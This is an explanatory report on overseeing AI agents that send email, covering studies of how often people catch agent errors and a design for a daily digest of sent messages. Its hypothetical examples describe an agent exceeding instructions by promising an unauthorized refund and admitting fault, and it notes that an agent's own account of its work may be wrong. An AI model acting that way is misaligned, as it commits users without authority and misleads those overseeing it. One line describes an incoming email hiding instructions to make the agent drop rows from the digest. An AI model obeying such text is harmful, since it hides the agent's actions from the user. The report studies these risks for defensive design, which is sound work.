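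The apology is probably the most expensive mistake relative to how harmless it looks. "I'm sorry about the damaged brackets" could be plain sympathy, but the next few words give Tom a reason to refuse a refund, which would be worth $288 at the new price if 60 brackets were damaged. Some laws make the same distinction, such as California's rule on apologies after accidents, which keeps expressions of sympathy out of evidence but not statements of fault. That rule wouldn't cover a dispute over brackets, but the app can still check whether a sentence assigns blame. A detector that looks only for promises of future action would miss this apology because it is about the past.

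Mary can find a third fault by checking each of her instructions against the email. She gave two, and the agent carried out only one. It didn't ask Tom what happened to the brackets, which she wouldn't discover by checking the email's statements alone.

Mary can now decide on each statement. She doesn't need to ratify the price because she authorized it beforehand. If Friday suits her, she can adopt the deadline by confirming it. If the agent had also invented the price, she couldn't hold Tom to a good price and reject the delivery terms that came with it, because under the Restatement a principal can't ratify only part of a single transaction.

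If Friday doesn't suit her, she should write before Tom books the machine time: "I need to correct two things in this morning's email. I can't promise the drawings by Friday, and we don't know yet what damaged the brackets. Can you tell me how you packed them? The price of $4.80 stands." Tom could still quote the first email in a dispute, but once he had read the second, he would find it harder to show that he had relied on the first.

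## How well people catch errors when they review messages

In a 2025 experiment, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty replies that an AI had drafted to patients. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child as a stomach bug.

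In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so at least 20% must have edited a draft but left the error in. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Nobody knows better than Mary what she agreed to, which gives her one advantage over these physicians. But they had the patient's message in front of them, while she may have to remember a phone call to recognize a false promise.

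### Later studies of clinicians

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* had a better result, though it was based on a single error. Six emergency physicians edited AI-drafted notes, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six removed the false statement, while the least experienced physician left it in.

*For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing. For example, an email might leave out Mary's question about the damaged brackets.

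In simulations covered by the same review, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note. At that pace, Mary would need two and a quarter hours to check 30 messages, although most emails are shorter than a clinical note.

In everyday practice, clinicians often reject AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots almost always had to edit drafts before sending them. These findings don't establish how well clinicians catch errors, because a physician who discards a draft for being too long may still be bad at spotting a wrong dose.

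### Reviewing a message or action beforehand

The experiment closest to Mary's situation before a message is sent is about private information. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), Zhang, Guo and Li gave each of 300 US adults one of six situations, such as answering their mother's question about work or updating colleagues on Slack. Participants wrote their own reply, then compared it with an agent's reply that gave away sensitive information. The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen between the two replies.

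Nearly half of participants (48%) preferred the agent's reply to their own or thought both were good. Harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in people's own replies to 38.4% if the agent's reply was sent only when they preferred it, and to 55.0% if it was also sent when they liked both. Many didn't object to the leak even though they had just written their own, usually more discreet, reply to the same message. Some who rejected the agent's reply objected to its tone or wording and never mentioned privacy.

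Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval prompts on 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Their answers varied widely by action. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were traveling, but 88% let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

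Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most commands are probably safe. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

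An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this comparison, because it used the result to justify making the check the default. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own, and Mary may read an email to a supplier more carefully than a programmer reads a routine command. In late October, Anthropic began extending the automated check to most Claude apps as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how this affects the approval that Claude's Gmail connector asks for before sending.

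### Checking what an agent has already done

In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had completed a task correctly. Every task contained an error. Participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) when they had only the chat and the results, and in 15 of 23 (65%) when they could also open a diagram of the steps the agent had taken.

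In one task, a badly worded instruction led the agent to post the wrong group of news articles to Slack. One of six participants noticed the error without the diagram, and five of six noticed it with the diagram. Across all tasks, people who looked only at the results were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared different sources, such as the instruction and the output, were right in 17 of 23. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so comparing may not explain the whole difference. One participant who missed an error said he saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and assumed the task had worked. Mary could make the same mistake if she asked for three emails and only counted the messages in her Sent folder.

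A better display doesn't always help people catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people check an agent's answers to research questions. Half of the answers were wrong. A new display listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them, and stated what the agent had assumed. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers. With the new display, people found errors faster but were more confident when they missed one (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

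*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar misplaced confidence among programmers. Thirty-six people used an AI agent to write code, some of which had defects that the automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%) before handing the code over. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

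| Study | What people checked | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted replies to patients | Before sending | Caught about 33% of faulty drafts |
| Zhang and colleagues | An agent's reply that leaked private information | Before sending | 52% preferred their own reply |
| Yan | Actions the user hadn't asked for | Before the action | Blocked 60% when approving every action |
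| Anthropic | One dangerous command per session | Before the action | Caught 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in an agent's code | After the agent wrote it, before handover | Fixed 39% |
| Wu and colleagues | Completed tasks, all with errors | After the action | Caught 30%, or 65% with a diagram |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Completed web research | After the action | Caught 54% of wrong answers with either display |

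No published experiment appears to have tested people reviewing email that an agent had already sent for them. Yan came close by asking participants, at the end of a simulated day, to mark each action that had taken place as fine, unwanted or uncertain, but the paper doesn't report their answers.

Reviewing sent mail could be easier or harder than these tasks. By morning, a puzzled reply from the supplier may have alerted Mary to a mistake. But she can no longer fix the email quietly, and the prospect of writing an awkward correction gives her a reason to decide it was good enough.

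### Why people miss faults

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of checking it, could explain why Zhang and colleagues' participants accepted disclosures they had avoided in their own replies. A plausible explanation from the agent can strengthen the bias. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent's process can also seem reasonable when it reads the thread and checks the calendar but then promises the wrong date.

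People respond less to something that keeps happening, which is called habituation. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The company's users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this gap may exist because plans need changing more often, but a plan also gives the reader a substantial decision to think about.

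People also tend to miss rare faults, because after a long run of good messages they expect the next one to be good too. Biro and colleagues suggested that the many correct drafts may have caused a "vigilance decrement", a decline in attention over time. Results from different studies roughly fit this explanation. People blocked 60% of unwanted actions when 7 of 18 actions were unwanted, caught a third of faulty drafts when 4 of 18 were faulty, and refused 14% of dangerous commands when there was one per session. But the tasks were very different, and Wu and colleagues' participants did badly even though every task had an error. An experiment would have to vary only the fault rate to show how much rarity matters.

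### How many faults would get through?

The number of faults a reviewer misses depends on three quantities:

```
missed faults = messages × fault rate × (1 − catch rate)
```

Suppose Mary's agent sends 30 messages a day and 1% of them have a fault. If she catches a third of the faults, as the physicians did, she misses 30 × 0.01 × 2/3 = 0.2 a day, or one every five days. At a fault rate of 5%, she misses one every day. The table gives the totals for a 30-day month, with catch rates from three of the studies:

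| Catch rate | Missed per month if 1% are faulty | Missed per month if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 9 | 45 |
| 14% (Anthropic's testers) | 7.8 | 38.9 |
| 33% (Biro's physicians) | 6 | 30 |
| 60% (Yan's participants approving every action) | 3.6 | 18.2 |

The two fault rates are assumptions, and the true rate will vary with the agent and the kind of mail. The catch rates apply only if Mary looks at every message. If she opens only half of them, a catch rate of 33% falls to about 17%, and she misses 7.5 or 37.5 faults a month, depending on the fault rate.

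The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but it may fall as the agent improves. Suppose a better model cuts the fault rate from 5% to 1%, and Mary, seeing fewer mistakes, becomes as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. She would then miss 7.8 faults a month, down from 30, whereas she would miss 6 if her catch rate stayed the same. She would still be much better off with the more reliable agent, even though she would catch a smaller share of its faults.

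Some missed errors do much more harm than others. Missing six awkward greetings matters less than missing one message that accepts a price increase, which is why it makes sense to rank messages by risk.

### Does review only shift the blame?

A critic could argue that review mainly serves to protect the company that makes the agent. On this view, the company knows that people miss many faults, adds a review screen anyway, and can then say that the user had every chance to object. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that listing and summarizing an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability". Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission systems, even the one that blocked the fewest unwanted actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities needed to do it.

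Review can work when the user has good evidence to check. The diagram in Wu and colleagues' study showed where the articles had actually gone, so participants could compare that with the instruction. The checklist in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study repeated the agent's account, so it marked a requirement as met whenever the agent wrongly reported meeting it. This difference may explain why only the diagram clearly improved accuracy. For Mary, a recipient list taken from the mail system should help more than a green check mark beside "Sent to the right person".

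The diagram helped little in another task, where an agent accepted a job candidate from a fictional place as European. Three of six people caught the mistake with the diagram and two of six without it, because the mistake was in the content of the CV rather than in the order of the steps. A false promise to a supplier is also a mistake in content, so Mary would need to see the sentence itself.

Showing people fewer items helps less reliably than readers might infer from Anthropic's figures on long sessions. One group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. Some of that gap may come from who saw the prompts, since participants who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it. But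 even counting the actions that the rules blocked automatically, this group stopped 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed every action. Most had chosen "ask me first" for nearly everything, so their rules handled few actions automatically.

Planted test errors could keep Mary alert, but the effect may fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall, people did no better after a visible failure than before one. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a kind of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who merely thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, or people may know they have experienced a failure only if they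 noticed it.

Test errors are more clearly useful for measuring how well someone reviews messages. An app could occasionally add an invented faulty message to the list of sent mail and reveal the test as soon as Mary reacts or finishes reading, so that she doesn't apologize to a supplier for an email that was never sent. If she caught 8 of 20, her catch rate would be about 40%. That estimate would be a better guide than her own confidence, though with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

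The objection is therefore a strong reason for a company not to rely on review as its main protection, but a weak reason to abandon review. At a 5% fault rate, a user who catches a third of the faults finds 15 a month that she could correct. The company remains responsible for the 30 she misses, because it can limit what the agent may send and she can't be perfectly attentive. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them. For messages that could cost a lot of money, an organization could also require a second person's approval, one of the remedies proposed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. If two people each caught a third of the faults independently, they would together catch 1 − (2/3)², or about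 56%. They would catch fewer if both tended to overlook the same faults, or if each assumed that the other had read the email.

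## Designing a digest of sent messages

People miss many faults even with the evidence in front of them, so a review screen should start with the messages most worth checking. A digest does this by selecting, shortening and ordering messages from the record of what was sent. Mary's digest might be a single screen at 5 p.m. that covers everything her agent has sent in the previous 24 hours.

A full log contains every action, including the searches and reads that led up to each email. According to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025), administrators' logs record each time Gemini opens a Gmail message on a user's behalf. An investigator may need that detail, but it gets in the way of a user who only wants to know what the agent told a supplier. A notification covers one event, as it happens. The agent's own account of its work, such as "I've replied to everyone", may be wrong, so a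 digest should take its list of messages from the mail and chat systems to include any the agent fails to mention.

### What products offered in late 2026

The daily summaries in the main assistants mostly cover incoming mail and unfinished work. Siegler gets one each morning from Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. In Muse, he also built a page that lists the emails he has to answer, with deadlines and links, and the replies he is waiting for. Google recently renamed Gemini Spark "Tasks". Its *Meet Tasks in Gemini* suggests scheduling a "Monday Brief" that reviews the past week's email and proposes a to-do list. The sample request asks Gemini to scan the inbox but doesn't mention the Sent folder.

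In the sample conversation on Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page, Duet gives the user more detail about a message before sending it than afterwards. When the user asks Duet to send a slide deck to an investor, Duet shows the recipient, subject and text and asks, "Send from you?" But after the user pays for a health permit, Duet reports only that it "asked the county for Nov 6 or 7", without quoting the request.

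Users of several products can check what an agent sent only in the ordinary Sent folder. Microsoft's Copilot can draft, edit and send an email from a chat. *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026) describes Copilot's changes as visible and reviewable because they happen directly in Outlook. To review a sent email, the user has to look through Sent Items, where Copilot's messages are mixed with the user's own. Google doesn't mention a list of sent email in Gemini Spark's task panel, so the user has to look in Gmail. The unrelated email app Spark lets an agent reschedule or pull back queued email, but its announcement doesn't mention a digest or a label for messages an agent has sent.

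OpenAI made dots available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can choose what a dot does on its own, review its work and pause it. The guide's examples are a presentation, social media posts and an app, which a user can correct before anyone else sees them. When a user reviews an email the agent has already sent, the recipient may have read it.

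A list of sent messages is easier to compile when the agent has its own address, because everything sent from that address is the agent's. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) presents such an address as a way to give Muse particular messages without giving it access to the whole inbox.

Claude Tag works in shared workspaces and channels, and Anthropic gives the organization's owners an Activity page with tabs for scheduled work, memory and network events. Claude's actions also appear in each connected service's audit log, under the account the organization set up for Claude. An owner who wants to see every message may therefore have to check several logs.

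Some smaller products have features that would suit a digest. Aerocall's *Activity Monitor* lets users filter an agent's actions by risk level and time. Tulpa, a personal agent, puts pending approvals in a daily briefing and links each approved action in its log to the original request.

The closest match to a digest of sent messages is *Gmail Digest* (iloveitaly, 2024), a small free program for people who have an assistant, "real or AI", working in their inbox. It works only with Gmail and produces a daily summary of all sent email, whether the user or an agent wrote it. Users can exclude particular recipients, but the summary will then omit any message sent to them by mistake. The project had four stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2025, so few people seem to have noticed it.

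Mary can improve on the plain Sent folder by telling her agent to label every thread it answers. Gemini Spark, for instance, can apply Gmail labels. But the agent may fail to label some threads, so Mary should still check the unlabeled messages occasionally.

### From the mail system to a ranked list

To build a digest, the app first fetches every message the agent has submitted since the previous digest, from each service the agent can use. Sent folders can be incomplete, so the app should compare the fetched messages with the message IDs it saved when they were sent.

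The digest program also has to fetch all the results. Agno's *Gmail Daily Digest*, a sample program for developers, warns that a Gmail search returns one page of results at a time. If a page holds ten messages and the agent sent 30, a program that stops after one page will miss 20. Waiting too long between digests can also leave messages out. TimelinesAI's *ChatGPT Agents* describes a log that keeps only the latest 100 replies an agent has sent, which at 30 a day covers little more than three days. If a service doesn't respond, the digest should name it. Otherwise Mary can't tell whether the agent sent nothing there or the app failed to check.

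The app then marks each message as draft, queued or sent. HappyFox's *How to view logs of an AI agent’s actions*, a guide to help-desk software, shows the labels "Waiting for approval" and "Completed". Mary needs finer distinctions, because "completed" could describe a message that was scheduled, sent or bounced. Drafts and queued messages belong in the digest because she can still change them before anyone receives them.

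Grouping messages by thread keeps the list short. If the agent wrote five emails to arrange one meeting, Mary needs only one row with the final time. The app should rank each row by the riskiest message in its thread. Otherwise, Mary could miss a promise in the second email because the fifth was only a polite reply. The app should also compare threads with the same person. If the agent agrees to $4.80 with Tom by email but offers him $4.60 by text, Mary can't see the contradiction by reading either thread alone.

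Ranking is the hardest step. A serious leak that nobody can undo seems to deserve the top row, but so does a message that Mary can still cancel. One way to decide is to estimate how much harm she can prevent by looking:

```
value of looking = chance of a fault × cost of the fault
                   × share of the cost she can still prevent
```

Under this formula, a leak that everyone has already read scores zero. Mary would still want to know about it, because she may need to warn someone or stop the agent from repeating it. So the app should show every likely serious fault and use the score only to sort them.

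### What each row contains

A row should let Mary compare what she asked for with what the recipient got. Ordinary software can copy most of the fields, while a language model chooses the sentences and explains why they matter:

| Field | Where it comes from | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Time and state | The mail or chat service | Nothing |
| Recipients, with full addresses | The address list the agent submitted | Nothing |
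| Key sentence | The message | Chooses it; software copies it exactly |
| Authorizing instruction | Mary's request or a rule she approved | Chooses it; software copies it exactly |
| Commitment | The model's reading of the message | Writes a short description |
| Reason for the rank | Checks on the recipient, tone and commitments | May write the explanation |
| Possible repair | The service's limits and the message's age | Nothing |

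The digest should quote the key sentence of each message because the recipient will rely on the agent's exact words. A model could summarize "We'll refund the full $1,850 this week" as "Reassured Dan about his complaint", which leaves out the refund. A quote can also mislead if the next sentence is "This depends on the manufacturer agreeing", so the app should include any condition attached to a promise and link to the full message.

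Quoting only the opening lines is less reliable. The approval cards in Honeytrail, a tool for business outreach, show the first two lines of each message and put the agent's reasoning behind a "Show details" link. Two lines may cover a short reply, but they would omit a promise made in the third paragraph of a longer message.

The quoted instruction should include any limits Mary set. xAI's guide to Grok Bot, *Approvals, security, and privacy*, advises users to state in the request where the bot must stop, and gives an example that forbids it to message an agency. If Mary wrote "Sort out Dan's complaint, but don't promise him money", quoting only the first half would make a refund look permissible. If the app finds no instruction, it should write "No matching instruction found" and not let the model infer one.

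The model also shouldn't be able to remove rows. An incoming email could contain hidden instructions to leave a message out of the digest. Ordinary software should therefore compile the list, and the model should only add explanations or move a message up.

Finally, each row needs a button for any fix that is still possible, such as cancelling a queued email or starting a correction. HappyFox's activity page is read-only, so its users go to another page to approve or cancel an action. Google tells Gemini Spark users to undo an action by following the link in Spark's confirmation and making the change in the Workspace app. That works for a calendar event, but once an email has left Gmail, the user has to send a correction.

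### Thirty messages in one day

Suppose Mary's agent handles 30 messages on Tuesday under standing approval. By 5 p.m. it has sent 29, and one is waiting to go out at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The digest opens with these rows:

| Message | Exact words | What Mary asked for | Why it is here | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Queued** for Wednesday, 8:00 a.m., to Dan Cole, a client | "We'll refund the full $1,850 this week." | "Sort out Dan's complaint about the counter." | Promises money; she never mentioned a refund | Cancel or edit it |
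| **Sent** at 9:12 a.m. to Bob Jones, Northside Supplies | "Here is the draft lease for you to check." | "Send Bob the lease." | Earlier emails about the lease went to Bob Smith at Harbor Legal | Ask Bob Jones to delete it; send it to Bob Smith |
| **Sent** at 11:46 a.m. to Priya Shah, a client | "As I have already told you, the drawings are not ready." | "Tell Priya the drawings need another week." | Sounds impatient; Mary normally begins "Hi Priya" | Call or write to her |

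Below them is a single line: "27 other messages in 19 threads: 14 about meeting times, 8 acknowledgments, 5 answers to questions. Checked Gmail and Slack at 5:00 p.m."

The app orders the messages by a rough estimate of the value of looking at each one. If it puts the chance that Mary didn't want the refund at 60%, the value of looking is 0.6 × $1,850 × 1 = $1,110, where the 1 means she can still prevent all of the cost. For the lease, it might estimate a 50% chance of a wrong recipient, a $3,000 cost and a preventable share of 40%, which gives $600. The email to Priya gets 0.4 × $1,000 × 0.7 = $280. A routine message, with a 1% chance of a $50 mistake, gets 50 cents.

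These figures are guesses, and small changes in them can alter the order. If a leaked lease would cost $6,000, its score rises to $1,200 and it moves above the refund. But both remain far above the routine mail, so the app can choose the right rows without precise estimates. Showing Mary the dollar scores would be misleading.

A plain list of the 29 sent messages, newest first, would put the lease 26th and the email to Priya 17th. Their rows might read "Bob Jones: Lease" and "Priya Shah: Re: Drawings", which look normal. The refund wouldn't be in the list, because the agent hasn't sent it yet. Putting the instruction beside the quote also gives Mary a reason to open the email to Priya, where she finds that the agent never mentioned the extra week.

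The ranking misses another mistake. At 2:20 p.m. the agent answered a courier who had asked where to deliver 500 brackets: "Yes, the same address as last time." Mary moved to a new warehouse last week and arranged everything by phone, so her mailbox contains only the old address, and the brackets go to a locked building. The ranking misses this because the email went to the right person, sounds normal and doesn't commit Mary to spending money. The app just counts it among the "5 answers to questions".

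The chronological list works better here. The email is ninth from the top and short enough to appear in full in a preview, so Mary might well notice it.

### Immediate alerts or a daily digest

An immediate alert gives Mary more time to fix a problem than a digest does, but if alerts interrupt her often, she learns to dismiss them. The app can choose between the two by estimating what she would lose by waiting for the digest. The refund ranks highest, but she loses nothing by waiting because the email doesn't go out until morning.

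If Mary could prevent 80% of the harm from the lease email at 9:12 a.m. but only 40% at 5 p.m., waiting costs 0.5 × $3,000 × 0.4 = $600. For the email to Priya, the preventable share might fall only from 80% to 70%, so waiting costs about $40. An app that sends alerts only when waiting costs more than $100 would interrupt Mary once that day, about the lease.

This depends on the alert arriving promptly. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* warns that the agent's monitors aren't ideal for time-critical tasks, so a user shouldn't rely on one to watch for misdirected email. An alert should also contain enough detail to act on. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) reports that since July, notifications have given more detail when the agent needs input, and Google doesn't send them to the user's phone if she is already in the task's thread on the web. An app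 could do the same with alerts about sent messages.

Most of the summaries described above arrive in the morning, which suits incoming mail. Mistakes in sent mail are easier to fix if the digest arrives in the late afternoon, when Mary can still phone Priya and has all evening to cancel the refund. A digest at 7:30 a.m. would leave her half an hour to cancel it.

### All messages or exceptions only

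If the digest showed only the exceptions, Mary could read three 60-word rows in about 45 seconds, instead of spending about 19 minutes on 30 full messages of average length.

An exceptions-only digest can show Mary only the kinds of fault its checks are designed to detect, and the courier's email passed every check. If she sees no flagged messages for two weeks, she may conclude that the agent makes no mistakes, when the checks might be missing them.

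A blogger on mejba.me liked how Gemini Spark handled incoming mail in a test. Spark put low-priority emails in an "ignored" summary with a one-line reason for each, so the user could see what it had set aside. For sent mail, the recipient and opening words would be more useful than a reason, because a reason such as "routine delivery question" would have hidden the address error.

Twenty-seven lines of about ten words each take just over a minute to read, so the best design at Mary's volume is to show the exceptions in full and every other message in one line. For an agent that sends 300 messages a day, those lines would take more than 12 minutes to read, and few people would do that every day. At that volume, the app would have to replace individual lines for routine mail with counts and rely more on sampling.

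### Random samples of routine mail

The app can also pick a few routine messages at random for Mary to read in full. If it picks three of the 27, the courier's email has an 11% chance of being among them. Random picks are therefore a poor way to catch a single mistake, but they work better for repeated ones. If the agent gave out the old address once a day, Mary would have a 1 − (24/27)^10, or about 69%, chance of seeing at least one of those emails within ten days, though she would still have to recognize the error.

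Sampling also tests the ranking, because repeated faults in the sample would show that it is missing something. If Mary reads three routine messages a day for 20 working days and finds no faults in the 60, the true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. If she recognizes only a third of the faults she sees, that upper limit rises to about 15%.

The results can help Mary decide what the agent may send without her seeing it first. In *AI should earn the right to hit send*, Reynar (2026) recommends approving every customer reply at first, then letting the AI send the kinds it keeps getting right. His company sells software that works this way, but the idea is sensible because an agent may be reliable about meeting times and unreliable about refunds. The trial has to be long enough, because even after 20 correct price quotes in a row, the fault rate for quotes could plausibly be 14%.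 Sampling should also continue after Mary stops approving each message of a given kind, since a price list or an address can change.

The drawback of sampling is that the user has to review messages that are nearly all fine. Three a day, at about 40 seconds each, take her two minutes. If she resents that, the app could show one a day, but reaching the same confidence would take longer.

### The privacy cost of another copy

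A digest gathers sensitive sentences from many conversations in one place. Mary's contains a client's complaint, a lease and a dispute about late drawings. If the app emails it to her, anyone with access to her mailbox can read it, including Rob and any other agent she has connected. A preview on her locked phone could show it to whoever is sitting next to her. The digest also describes Dan's and Priya's affairs, and they have no say in how it is compiled or sent.

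The app can reduce the risk by storing only message IDs and fetching the quotes when Mary opens the digest. But then the evidence is lost if someone deletes the original message, and deletion in Slack can be permanent. A reasonable compromise is to fetch routine messages on demand and keep exact copies only of messages that contain a commitment or a likely fault.

How much stored data a digest adds depends on what the service already keeps. Google (2026) says Gemini in Gmail processes only what the user asks for and doesn't retain the data, so a digest that kept last month's quotes would be a new store of correspondence. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists messages written by agents and details of their connector calls among the data the service can store. A digest that drew on those records could avoid creating another full copy.

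Automatic deletion limits how much an intruder could find. Google's *Find & manage your Gemini in Workspace conversation history* lists options to delete conversations automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, or only by hand. Routine rows in a digest could expire much sooner, perhaps after 30 days, since Mary has little use for an old lunch confirmation. She should keep rows that record promises or prices until the deal is finished and the time for any dispute has passed.

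Mary's instructions to the agent need the same care as the messages it sends. Google lets people with personal accounts review and delete the prompts they gave Gemini. If Mary deletes "Sort out Dan's complaint about the counter" to protect Dan's privacy, she also loses the best evidence that she never authorized a refund. The app should warn her before she deletes an instruction that a saved commitment depends on.
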